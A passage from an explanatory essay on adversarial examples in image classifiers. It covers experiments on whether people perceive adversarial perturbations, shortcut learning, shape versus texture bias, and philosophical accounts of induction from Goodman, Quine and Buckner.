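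Elsayed and colleagues also ran trials in which both answers were wrong. For example, they perturbed a photograph of an aeroplane towards "dog" and asked whether it showed a cat or a dog. If the perturbation only made the aeroplane harder to see, people should have chosen each answer equally often. They chose the attacker's target more than half the time for all three pairs of classes, so the perturbation must have given them some information about the target class.

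Calling these answers mistakes requires a standard other than the participants' own judgment. Elsayed and colleagues point out that if adversarial examples were defined by disagreement with human judgment, nobody could make one for humans. They therefore treat the label people give the original photograph as correct and assume the perturbation is too small to change the true class. By this standard, a hurried person can misclassify a picture they would classify correctly with more time.

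Some of the effect remained when Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit for images of cats and dogs. Participants misclassified 13.5% of the adversarial images and 8.9% of the controls. However, the researchers note that perturbations this large may hide the details that distinguish a cat from a dog, whereas flipped perturbations hide other parts of the picture.

### Guessing the network's label

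Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, gave people unlimited time and, in most of their eight experiments, asked them to "think like a machine" and guess which label a network had given an image. Many of the images were the fooling images of Nguyen and colleagues, which don't look like any particular object. When people chose between the network's label and a random one, they picked the network's 74% of the time. In one experiment, the researchers instead asked "What is this?" and offered 48 labels, and the results hardly changed.

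Zhou and Firestone mostly report the share of participants who agreed with the network more often than chance. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the data and calculated how often the average participant agreed with the network.

| Images and task | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Agreement by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
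| Fooling images, network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Fooling images, network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Fooling images, guess the network's label from 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Fooling images, "What is this?", 48 labels | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Images resembling static, pick one of eight to match a label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits, nine labels | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
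| Photographs with a small altered patch, two labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Altered 3D objects, two labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The high percentages in the first column show only that the agreement is not due to chance. With 48 images and 48 labels, a participant who matched the network on two images counted as agreeing with it. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that about 45% of blindfolded participants would have counted as agreeing under Zhou and Firestone's rule. In the two experiments with 48 labels, none of the 335 participants agreed with the network on half or more of the images.

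The remaining agreement came largely from a few images. One image labelled "chain-link fence" did look like a chain-link fence. Others had a colour or shape that fit the network's label but also fit many other labels. Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using such features to eliminate the wrong options, so they tested alternatives that shared those features. For a picture with a glowing orange curve that the network had labelled a volcano, they offered volcano, lighter, missile and table lamp. Across ten images, people chose the network's label 28.5% of the time with these competing options and 49.8% of the time with random ones, compared with 25% expected from guessing. The network had given its label more than 99% confidence with all 1,000 classes available.

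This test is somewhat biased because the researchers picked the competing labels by eye to suit each picture. People may well have seen a resemblance to both a volcano and a lamp. Still, the result shows that people associate the picture with a group of objects, while the network assigns it to one.

People's agreement with the network also depended on which image represented a class. When the researchers replaced the images that other people had judged most like their labels with those judged least like them, agreement fell from well above chance to below it, although the network was just as confident. In another experiment, they made static-like images that ordinary ImageNet networks confidently recognised. People matched these to their labels no better than chance overall, and they didn't do significantly better than chance on any single image. Finally, the researchers selected 20 images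 that at least nine of ten networks classified alike. People choosing between competing labels again did slightly worse than chance, so networks can agree with each other about an image without people agreeing with them.

Zhou and Firestone accept that participants probably didn't recognise most of these images as objects. They compare the task to looking at a cloud that resembles a dog but doesn't appear to be one. A standard classifier's output can't reflect this distinction because it has no "none of these" option. Their experiments therefore show that people can find some of the resemblances behind a network's answer, but not that people would give that answer themselves.

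Most of these pictures also have no original object for the network to misclassify. We can learn little from them about whether the faint patterns that Ilyas and colleagues studied affect people looking at an ordinary photograph.

### Two versions of the same photograph

Veerabadran and colleagues tested fainter perturbations. Participants compared two perturbed copies of the same photograph, so the original object was not a factor in their decision. They saw the copies side by side for as long as they wanted. The ℓ∞ limits on the perturbations were 2, 4, 8 and 16 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. Each of the three main experiments had about 390 participants.

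In the first experiment, people saw two copies of a cat photograph, one perturbed to raise the networks' score for "cat" and the other to lower it. Asked which looked more like a cat, they tended to choose the one with the higher score, but the perturbations might simply have sharpened one picture and blurred the other.

The next experiment used two copies of each photograph, all of other objects. One copy had a perturbation towards the target class, and the other had the mirror image of that perturbation. The two perturbations had the same size and texture, but people might still have chosen whichever copy looked more distorted. A separate test found that the unmirrored perturbation did look more distorted, but this didn't explain people's choices.

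The last experiment controls best for damage to the image. People saw two copies of an image, such as one of an omelette, with one copy perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some blocks of trials they had to choose the more cat-like copy, and in others the more truck-like one. Their choices changed with the question in the direction that the networks' scores predicted. If they had always preferred the clearer or the more distorted copy, they would have chosen the same one for both questions. The perturbations must therefore carry some information about the class that people can use.

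The effect is reliable but small. Averaged over the four budgets, people chose the predicted copy on roughly 53% to 55% of trials in the first experiment and 55% to 57% in the other two. With a budget of only two brightness steps, people in the last experiment chose it on 52% of trials. A network that was not used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. If people and the network chose at random whenever the perturbation had no influence, these last two figures imply that it determined about 4% of people's choices and 71% of the network's.

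The task also makes the influence stronger than it is in ordinary viewing. When people classified single images, they made few errors even at a budget of 16 steps. The bias appears only when the visible object doesn't answer the question, which may be one people wouldn't normally ask about an object such as an omelette.

### Small changes that people do see

All the perturbations that Veerabadran and colleagues tested left the original object easy to recognise. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found that perturbations from adversarially trained networks can change what people report seeing. They perturbed photographs using several ResNet-50 networks that differed only in how robust their training had made them. They recruited 119 people, showed them perturbed images for 200 milliseconds each, without a mask, and asked them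 to choose from nine classes, such as dog, frog, crab and insect.

Perturbations from an ordinary network had almost no effect on people. But when perturbations with a budget of 30 came from a network adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3, about 90% of the time people no longer reported the original class. When the perturbations targeted a particular class, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by guessing. Blending in part of a real photograph of the target class, within the same budget, did not have this effect. Viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference, so the result doesn't depend on a short glance.

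An ℓ2 budget of 30 is small compared with the distance between two ImageNet photographs, which is typically about 130, and random noise with a norm of 30 doesn't impair people's recognition. But the budget is much larger than most benchmarks allow, and ten times the one the network was trained on. The usual ℓ∞ budget for ImageNet, 4/255, allows an ℓ2 distance of only about 6. A perturbation of 30, spread evenly, changes every pixel value by about 20 brightness steps.

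Random changes of this size therefore don't alter the category people see, but some other changes do. Gaziv and colleagues call these exceptions "wormholes", short routes through the space of images from one perceived class to another. They seem to be common, since the method worked nearly as well on photographs from social media as on those from ImageNet. No one knows whether every photograph has one, or whether the same route works for everybody. Perturbations had to be about twice as strong to disrupt people's judgments as much as they disrupted those of a second network of the same robust kind.

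It is less clear that these people were wrong. If a perturbation draws a faint but recognisable crab over a dog, someone who reports a crab may be describing the picture accurately. If so, wormholes may be another sign that pixel distance is a poor measure of similarity. Elsayed and colleagues could use people's answers after a longer look as the standard, but that doesn't work here because a longer look may not restore the original answer. Whether or not these people were wrong, a classifier that matched them would have to change its answer too, and one that stayed robust to all perturbations of this size would be excessively invariant.

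The same approach can make objects easier to recognise. *L-WISE* (2024) describes small perturbations that raise a network's score for the correct class and help people choose that class. It is not always clear whether the perturbations strengthen evidence already in the photograph or add more. In one enhanced picture, something like a whole extra antelope appeared in the foreground.

### Attacked images that no longer fit their labels

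If small perturbations can change what people see, some errors counted in robustness tests may not be errors. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, using the network that leads the CIFAR-10 table on RobustBench. AutoAttack had fooled it on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images within the standard budget of 8/255. Three members of the research team classified these attacked images and rated their confidence as low or high. OpenAI's GPT-4 also classified them.

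The researchers treated an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four people gave it the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the people chose the same wrong label as the network, often because the picture now clearly showed another kind of object. The rest were mostly too ambiguous to classify.

Bartoldson and colleagues then estimated how people would do on the whole test. They assumed that people would correctly classify the 7,371 attacked images that the network got right, and added the average number that people got right among the rest:

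(7,371 + 1,675) / 10,000 = 90.46%

The estimated score for people is close to the limit of about 90% predicted for networks by extrapolating from the effects of more data and computation. If both estimates are right, no amount of scaling would bring the benchmark score near 100%, and people would not reach 100% either. Removing the invalid images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

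The figure of 90.46% is a rough estimate. It comes from three people who knew the purpose of the study and saw pictures only 32 pixels wide. They misclassified more than a tenth of these photographs even without a perturbation, so the attack does not account for all of the shortfall from 100%.

The estimate also applies only to images made to fool one network. An attack on a network that classified images exactly as people do would search for perturbations that change people's answers, and it might find them for some of the 7,371 images that this network withstood. The ceiling for a perfectly human-like network could then be lower than 90%. Even so, most of this network's failures were real, since 1,902 of the 2,629 attacked images were still valid.

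*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes the same problem with attacks within 8/255 on a defence for CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. After one attack, people mostly saw a house as a road, and after another they saw the sea as a mountain. The note says that successful attacks "not infrequently" affected people this way but gives no rate. Such cases seem to become more common as defences improve, probably because an attack on a robust network has to change features that people also use.

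Tests of robustness can also miss images that have become unrecognisable. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) used large perturbations that turned the object into coloured noise but left a network fully confident in the correct label. In a pilot study with only five participants, people were allowed to answer "cannot tell" and did worse than the network. Most of the evidence came from a second network used as a stand-in for people. Its accuracy fell to 48.5% on images that the attacked network still classified perfectly. Random noise of the same size lowered the second network's accuracy even further, so these perturbations are remarkable for preserving the attacked network's answer, not for hiding the object especially well.

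### Shared sensitivities or a slight overlap

Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images. They think people's answers depend mostly on the visible object, while networks give these patterns much more weight. Dujmović and colleagues, who wrote before those experiments, accept that people have some sensitivity to non-robust features but consider it too weak to count as a similarity in how people and networks recognise objects. In Elsayed and colleagues' experiment, replacing normal images with perturbed ones lowered people's accuracy by less than ten percentage points, while the networks misclassified the same perturbed images with high confidence.

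People and networks may disagree partly because of the limits of human eyesight. Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in the perturbed panda, but they argue that the limits of the eye or the screen may explain this better than any difference in how people and networks recognise objects. Dujmović and colleagues reply that networks also fail on changes that people see clearly, such as a new colour or an unusual pose. They add that the same algorithm made both the fooling images that people could match to a label and the ones they couldn't. So eyesight can't explain the whole gap, although it may explain much of it for the faintest perturbations.

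If people and networks used the same patterns with different weights, stronger perturbations should affect people more, and the images that most affect networks should also most affect people. In Veerabadran and colleagues' data, people's bias did grow as larger perturbations were allowed. The second prediction holds only weakly, since the correlation between an image's effect on people and its effect on a separate network was between 0.13 and 0.29. Noise must explain some of this weakness, because people's choices were close to chance, but the data do not show that people and networks rank the images in nearly the same way.

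Gaziv and colleagues' results are harder to explain by weights alone. At the same budget, perturbations from a robust network changed most of people's answers, while those from an ordinary network changed very few. An ordinary network's perturbations probably contain mostly features that people don't use, so making them larger mostly adds more of those features. A robust network relies less on fragile patterns, so an attack on it has to use features that matter more to people.

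Even robust networks don't fully match human perception. Reznik and colleagues made controversial stimuli, which are images that two robust networks confidently put in different classes. They used an image generator to keep the pictures object-like and did not limit them to small changes from a photograph. Sixty people chose between the two networks' labels, with ten people judging each of the 1,008 images. The majority answer of the other participants predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, but the four networks used to find the images predicted it only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time.

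The four networks' average score was low because people had to choose between two networks' labels. Every answer matched exactly one of the two, so the average had to be about 50%. The more informative result is that none of the four did better than the others. In a simulation where people's choices followed one network, that network scored at least 85%, so a network with nearly human categories would have stood out.

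Seventeen other robust networks, which were not used in the search, provide a fairer comparison. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Chance agreement is 50%, so the networks were 17.3 points above chance and people were 31.3 points above it. The images were unusually difficult because Reznik and colleagues had chosen ones that robust networks would disagree on.

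This result is compatible with Gaziv and colleagues' findings. Altering a picture to greatly increase a robust network's "dog" score may add features that people also associate with dogs, but the network's boundary between dogs and lions can still differ from people's, especially for images very unlike its training photographs.

People also disagree about images near a classifier's decision boundary. For *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025), researchers generated about 20,000 digit-like images near these boundaries and collected 116,715 usable answers from 246 people. They designed the images to reveal differences between observers, so the majority's answer is a less reliable label for these images than for an ordinary photograph.

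The evidence supports a sensitivity shared by people and networks, which is very weak for ordinary networks and considerably stronger for robust ones. It is safe to assume that people's answers stay the same under most small attacks on ordinary networks, as long as people can look properly and name what they see. This assumption is less safe for attacks on the most robust networks. People can use a faint pattern when a forced choice gives them nothing better to go on, but they don't normally rely on it to recognise an object.

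## Salient features, shortcuts and causes

People mostly ignore the faint patterns in adversarial images and name the object they can see. But how easily people see a feature doesn't determine whether it is good evidence. Photographs contain many conspicuous things that would mislead a classifier, such as a photographer's watermark. To say what is wrong with a particular feature, we need to separate four properties that are easy to confuse.

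### Four properties of a feature

A feature is salient if people notice it and rely on it when they make the same judgment as the classifier. A feature is stable if it still predicts the label when conditions change, for example with a new camera, season or country. Robustness, as defined earlier, concerns only perturbations within the budget. A feature is causally connected with the class if it depends on the object itself. One way to check is to imagine swapping the object for one of another class while keeping the scene and camera the same. If a car replaced a cow in a meadow, the hide would disappear but the grass would stay.

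The entries in this table are rough judgments. Robustness refers to the usual budget of 8/255.

| Feature and class | Salient | Robust | Stable | Causally connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outline of a cat, for "cat" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Watermark on one photographer's horse pictures, for "horse" | Visible, but people ignore it | Yes | No | No |
| Grass, for "cow" | Partly | Yes | No | No |
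| Water, for "ship" | Partly | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Antlers, for "deer" | Yes | Yes | No, most deer shed them every year | Yes |
| Faint surface grain, for "real leather" | Rarely | No | In sharp pictures | Yes |
| A scanner's noise pattern, for "pneumonia" | No | No | No | No |

A rule allowing only salient features would exclude both the leather grain and the scanner noise, although the grain is part of the leather and the noise has nothing to do with the patient. A rule allowing only robust features would also exclude both, but it would allow the watermark.

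### Shortcut learning

Most photographs of cows show them on grass. Grass therefore predicts "cow" in the training images and in test images from the same source, but a network that relies on it may miss a cow on a beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls this kind of rule a shortcut. A rule that fits only the training images fails on new ones, so an ordinary test exposes it. A shortcut passes that test and fails only when conditions change. The rule the designers intended would pass the test and also work under the changed conditions.

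In the best-known medical example, *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from two sources. About 34% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York had a pneumonia diagnosis, compared with about 1% of those from the US National Institutes of Health. The network's score is the probability that it ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without, so guessing gives 0.5. It scored 0.931 on new images from the same two sources but 0.815 on images from Indiana University.

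Ranking the images by hospital alone would have scored 0.861 on the first test. A network could easily do this, since a separate one trained to identify the hospital was right more than 99.9% of the time. The clues included the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of an X-ray to mark left and right.

This doesn't prove that the pneumonia network used such marks. However, when the researchers increased the difference in pneumonia rates between the two sources, networks did better on new images from those sources but not on images from elsewhere. We would expect this if the networks had partly learned to recognise the hospital.

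The hospital is evidence in a sense, since a patient at a hospital with many pneumonia cases is more likely to have pneumonia. But the metal token in the X-ray only indicates where the patient was examined, and another hospital will have different marks and different pneumonia rates. A radiologist can see the token and knows to disregard it.

### Adversarial examples as a kind of shortcut

In a comment in the Distill exchange, Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks argue that the hypothesis of Ilyas and colleagues is a special case of this problem. Researchers who study changes in conditions already accepted that networks fail because they rely on superficial correlations in their training data. An attacker's perturbation is then the worst possible change in conditions, and we should expect adversarial examples wherever networks have learned such correlations.

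In the main example, which doesn't involve an attack, researchers filtered ImageNet photographs to keep only the finest detail, leaving images that look plain grey to people. Networks trained and tested on these images still chose the correct label from 1,000 options about half the time. People can see the detail if a program increases its contrast, so they overlook it partly because it is faint.

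Gilmer and Hendrycks also dispute that adversarial training stops networks from relying on superficial patterns. It makes networks more robust to changes in fine and medium detail but can make them less robust to changes that cover large areas. In one comparison, it lowered accuracy on foggy images from 85.7% to 55.3%. They conclude that researchers should test networks on many kinds of change instead of concentrating on small perturbations.

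Ilyas and colleagues agreed that small perturbations are only a small part of what networks should withstand. They also welcomed the grey images as further evidence that networks use any useful feature, even one people can't understand. But they thought most researchers had treated sensitivity to noise as a flaw that better models would remove, and that the idea that it might come from useful features was therefore less familiar than Gilmer and Hendrycks suggest.

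The fog result is good evidence that robustness and stability are different properties. The word "superficial" is less helpful because it can mean either that people don't notice a pattern or that the pattern has no causal connection with the class. The fine detail in a photograph of a cat may come from its fur and may appear in every sharp photograph of a cat. An attacker can erase this detail, but that doesn't make it causally unrelated to the class in the way that a hospital's metal token is.

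### The cue-conflict test

People and networks have been compared most closely on their use of shape and texture. Researchers at first assumed that networks recognise objects by shape, as people do. The standard test of this assumption comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), by Geirhos and colleagues. CNNs, or convolutional neural networks, apply the same small filters across the whole image.

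The test uses a style-transfer program to repaint one picture with the local surface patterns of another, giving a cat the skin of an elephant, for example. People see each image briefly and click on one of 16 categories, guessing if they are unsure. Networks choose from the same categories. The researchers used only objects and textures that all four of their networks had classified correctly, so a network that answered "elephant" had also recognised the cat in the original picture.

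Answers that match neither the shape nor the texture don't count. The score is

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 22.1% for a ResNet-50 and between 17.2% and 42.9% for the three other networks. People nearly always identified a cat with elephant skin as a cat, while most of the networks usually classified it as an elephant.

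Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) tested two networks on silhouettes, outline drawings, glass figurines and silhouettes filled with another object's texture, and the networks did poorly on all of them. When the researchers disrupted the overall shape of silhouettes but kept the local features, people's accuracy fell to 28%, while the networks gave the same labels as before. When they changed the contour locally, people had no difficulty, but the networks could no longer classify the objects. *Hierarchical abstraction drives human-like 3-D shape processing in deep learning models* describes this local change as tiny serrations along the edge, which reduced the networks' accuracy to below chance. Baker and colleagues conclude that networks use short stretches of edge and how they relate to one another, but not the shape of the whole object.

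### How newer networks score

Shape bias has risen much higher since then. Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, report 87% for their largest model. A transformer compares distant parts of an image directly, whereas a convolutional network combines neighbouring parts step by step. Factors other than size and design also influence shape bias. Oliveira, Marques and Oliveira (2023), in *Connecting metrics for shape-texture knowledge in computer vision*, found that more accurate networks generally have a higher shape bias, but families of networks differ considerably.

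Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Are Vision Language Models Texture or Shape Biased and Can We Steer Them?*, studied models that answer questions about images in words. They could move shape bias between 49% and 72% just by changing the wording of the prompt. At least in these models, a low score doesn't mean that the model can't detect the shape, because it may have detected both shape and texture and reported the texture.

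The score also does not measure how well a network recognises shape or texture. Suppose one network answers with the shape on 60 of 100 images and the texture on 20, while another answers with the shape on 15 and the texture on 5. Both have a shape bias of 75%, although the first recognised four times as many shapes. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, published in 2026, reports shape and texture answers separately for five leading networks on images that showed only an object's outer contour and a conflicting texture.

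| | Correct by shape | Correct by texture | Shape as a share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks | 35% | 27% | 56% |
| People | 87% | 56% | 61% |

The shares in the last column are almost equal, but people recognised the shape about two and a half times as often as the networks did. People were told whether to report the shape or the texture, whereas the networks' figures come from the probabilities they gave to each answer. People's share therefore doesn't measure a preference. This difference in tasks can't explain the gap in shape recognition, because people's 87% is higher than the networks' shape and texture figures combined.

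*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) proposes a test that does not use the ratio. Each item is a pair of pictures made of the same pieces in different arrangements. One might show a wolf and the other an elephant. A network scores only if it recognises both. Since the local texture is the same in the two pictures, a network that doesn't use the arrangement can't get both right. Of the 86 models tested, the best were transformers trained without labels or with text descriptions, including DINOv2 and EVA-CLIP. BagNet, which uses only small patches and not their positions, scored no better than chance.

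BagNet can't represent the shape of a whole object. According to the review *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023), it still makes errors similar to those of several standard convolutional networks, which suggests that those networks also rely largely on local evidence.

Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, argues that more data and better training will not change this for purely feed-forward convolutional networks, in which information passes only from earlier layers to later ones. Kayyam blames their design and thinks only new designs can integrate evidence across a whole image. This seems too strong as a claim about which features the networks rely on, since Geirhos and colleagues raised a ResNet-50's shape bias to 81% by training it on repainted photographs. It is more plausible as a claim about what the networks can represent. A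 network can rely on the cat's contour over the elephant's skin by using short pieces of edge, without representing how they fit together.

### More than 200 networks and the silhouettes

In September 2026, the journal iScience published a broader comparison by Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University's Grossman School of Medicine. Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026) describes the design. The team altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories and showed them to people and to more than 200 networks of many designs and training methods. Some of the altered pictures were:

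- black silhouettes, with the outline but nothing inside it
- isolated textures, such as fur with no contour
- many small copies of an object filling the picture, which keep its internal details but remove the large outline

The networks did worse than people whenever the object could be identified only by its overall silhouette. None fully reproduced people's pattern of successes and failures across all the conditions. Using silhouettes avoids the main weakness of the cue-conflict test, because a silhouette contains no competing texture that a network might classify instead.

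It is harder to say why the networks do worse than people on silhouettes. Voss (2026), in *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot*, calls the problem structural, not a matter of data or scale, but also gives training on large collections of photographs as the leading explanation. Comparing trained networks can't show which explanation is right, because networks of very different designs may share a weakness from learning on similar photographs. Black shapes on a white background are rare in those photographs, whereas people have seen shadows, road signs and picture books since childhood. Training some of the same designs on many silhouettes, then testing them on silhouettes of new classes, would help separate the two explanations.

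### Whether shape bias makes a network robust

If texture were the main source of fragile features, a network that preferred shape should be harder to attack. An outline often contrasts strongly with the background, so a change of eight brightness steps can't erase it, but the same change can easily erase a faint surface pattern.

The evidence is clearer in the opposite direction. Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that adversarial training makes networks rely more on shape and less on texture. But the training could increase both shape bias and robustness without either causing the other. In *Does Enhanced Shape Bias Improve Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) tried to separate the effect of shape bias on robustness to noise, blur and similar image damage. Training on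 photographs repainted in various styles improves both shape bias and this kind of robustness. When they increased shape bias in other ways, robustness did not improve. They conclude that the variety of styles in the training images improves robustness, and that shape bias is a by-product.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training*, trained networks to use both shape and texture, which raised one network's accuracy under adversarial attack by 14.4 percentage points. They used Goodfellow's single-step attack, so the gain might disappear under a stronger one.

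Baker and colleagues' serrated silhouettes are a more direct reason for doubt. A black silhouette has no surface texture, so a network that recognises one must be using its contour. Yet serrations too small to trouble people made the networks fail. The serrations change pixels by more than the usual limit, so this is not a test of robust accuracy, but it shows that evidence from shape can be fragile too. A preference for shape probably protects a network only if the network uses the large-scale arrangement that people use, and shape bias doesn't measure whether it does.

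### Classes that a surface defines

Researchers often treat a higher shape bias as an improvement, which is reasonable for the categories in the cue-conflict test, such as cats, bottles and aeroplanes. A bottle's shape stays much the same when the light or the label changes, and is closely related to its use. But some of these categories hardly have a texture of their own. For "bottle texture", Geirhos and colleagues used pictures of many bottles side by side, in which each bottle still has its shape. The test's categories are therefore better suited to classification by shape than fabrics or kinds of stone would be.

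Many ImageNet classes are dog breeds, and the coat is often a good guide to the breed. A leopard and a jaguar have similar outlines, but the jaguar's rosettes usually have small spots inside them. Linen and cotton have no characteristic outline. In such cases the surface is causally connected with the class, and a network that ignored it would classify less accurately.

People also rely on different features for different classes. *Contributions of Shape, Texture, and Color in Visual Recognition* (2022) describes an experiment that sorted classes by whether shape, texture or colour identified them best. Participants saw each image reduced to one of these cues, together with two example images for each class. For the 14 texture classes, they were right 40.0% of the time from texture and 33.1% from shape, where guessing would give about 7%. Texture was therefore only slightly more useful than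 shape for these classes. The figures depend on how well a program separated the cues, since an extracted "texture" may lose detail that people would normally use.

Young children make a similar distinction. Soja, Carey and Spelke (1991), in *Ontological Categories Guide Young Children's Inductions of Word Meaning*, taught two-year-olds new words. When the word named a solid object, the children applied it to other things of the same shape, even if they were made of a different material. When it named a substance such as a cream or a paste, they applied it to other portions of the same material, whatever their shape.

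Shape is a good feature for recognising many things with everyday names, because their shape is stable and connected with what they do. Relying on it is therefore more than a human habit, though it isn't the right feature for every class. If a network relies on the grass behind a cow, we can explain its mistake without mentioning human vision, because the grass would still be there if the cow were not. Recognising leather by a grain nobody notices is not this kind of mistake, although a network that does so may still be easy to attack.

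## Induction, natural kinds and artefacts

A surface grain that people don't notice can be good evidence that a photograph shows leather. A classifier that relies on this grain extends a pattern from the photographs its designers collected to new ones, which philosophers call induction. The collected photographs alone can't determine which patterns to extend. In two well-known accounts, the choice also depends on how people already classify things. If human habit is the only reason to favour the features people notice, the features they don't notice might be just as fit for induction.

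### Green and grue

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman made the problem precise in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Pick a time t in the future. An object is grue if either

- someone examines it before t and it is green, or
- nobody examines it before t and it is blue.

An object does not have to change colour to be grue. An emerald that a jeweller examined last year is grue because it is green, while one that stays underground until after t is grue only if it has been blue all along.

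Every emerald examined so far is green, so every one of them is also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but they disagree about every emerald that nobody examines before t. More emeralds don't help. Let E be the evidence that n emeralds, all examined before t, were green. Each hypothesis predicts E with certainty, so Bayes' rule gives

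P(all green | E) / P(all grue | E) = P(all green) / P(all grue)

Someone who starts out thinking "all emeralds are green" a thousand times more probable than "all emeralds are grue" will still think so after seeing ten green emeralds, or ten million. The evidence can rule out "all emeralds are red", but it never changes the ratio between green and grue, so the preference for green has to come from somewhere other than the evidence.

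Goodman uses a companion word, bleen, to answer the objection that grue is a defective predicate because its definition mentions a time. Bleen applies to things examined before t if they are blue and to other things if they are green.

| Actual colour | Examined before t | Not examined before t |
|---|---|---|
| Green | grue | bleen |
| Blue | bleen | grue |

Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen", so to that person "green" is the word whose definition includes a time.

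The rest of science gives us reasons to prefer green. Emeralds owe their colour to traces of elements such as chromium, and unexamined emeralds could be blue only if their chemistry or the behaviour of light were different. But this assumes that "chromium" and "absorbs red light" are themselves suitable for predictions about unexamined cases. Goodman called such predicates projectible, and the riddle is to explain what makes a predicate projectible.

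A familiar predicate can also lead to false predictions. Chemists had classed xenon as inert because no sample had ever reacted. On 23 March 1962 Neil Bartlett made it react with platinum hexafluoride. A contrived predicate meaning "unreactive if tested before that day, reactive if tested later" would have fitted all the earlier tests and predicted Bartlett's result better, although nobody had any reason to choose it. Bartlett succeeded because he had found the right reagent, and the date made no difference.

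### Entrenchment and inherited similarity

Goodman's own answer is that people have used "green" in a great many predictions, while nobody has seriously predicted anything with "grue". He called this history of use entrenchment. When two generalisations fit the same evidence but conflict, we should project the one whose predicates are better entrenched. For Goodman, entrenchment makes a category right, so we can't explain why a category is entrenched by saying that it was right all along. This leaves open whether our categories are more than a historical accident.

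W. V. Quine tried to close that gap in the essay "Natural Kinds" (1969). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) defines a natural kind as a grouping that reflects the structure of the natural world rather than human interests. Quine used the term more loosely, for groups of things that we find similar. People are born finding some things more alike than others, and they expect similar things to behave similarly. Ancestors whose sense of similarity matched real regularities were better at predicting food and danger, so they left more descendants. We therefore have some reason to trust our sense of similarity.

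This explains why people respond to green, but it is weaker as a solution to Goodman's riddle. Until t, ancestors who grouped things by grue would have picked the same fruit as everyone else and had just as many children, so selection could not have removed them. A defender of Quine can reply that an eye sensitive to grue would have to register whether anyone had examined the object before t, and no known eye works like that. But this reply relies on biology and physics, which are themselves products of induction. Quine accepted this circularity because he thought we can only repair our beliefs using other beliefs.

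*Goodman and the Project of a Constructional Definition of “Valid Induction”* objects on Goodman's behalf that discoveries about the psychology of induction may help to adjust the theory but can't replace entrenchment. Goodman wanted a rule that determines which inductions are valid, and a causal history of our habits doesn't supply one.

In a passage reproduced in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), Quine describes science as moving away from our inherited, "immediate, subjective, animal sense of similarity" towards similarity as scientific hypotheses define it. The clearest case is colour, which Quine calls "king in our innate quality space" but says counts for little in the universe at large (quoted in Khalidi, *Naturalizing Kinds*). Chemists compare substances by their molecules, and biologists compare organisms by their ancestors or genes. Quine expected each mature science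 to define its own measure in this way, until it no longer needed a general notion of similarity.

The file *Notes on Quine's Natural Kinds* (1987), which carries the initials of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, suggests that AI researchers should evade this problem instead of solving it. In a sense they have, since nobody gives an image network a theory of projectible predicates. Its design and training algorithm make some patterns easier to learn than others, which has much the same effect as the starting probabilities in the calculation above. Researchers then check the network on test photographs, but these usually come from the same source as the training photographs, so they are like more emeralds examined before t.

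### Buckner's argument

The philosopher Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, argues that adversarial examples reopen the question Quine seemed to have settled. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Some of the features that make networks vulnerable to attack help to predict the classes of new, unaltered photographs, so they are not just noise in one training set.
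2. People can't recognise these features, so the features lie outside our inherited sense of similarity.
3. Quine's defence of that sense is only pragmatic. It gives us a reason to trust the features that strike us as natural, but no reason to think that other features can't be projected.
4. Quine expected mature sciences to keep whatever classifications predict best, whether or not they match what people find similar.
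5. Features that only networks detect may therefore be fit for induction, and progress in some sciences may depend on them.

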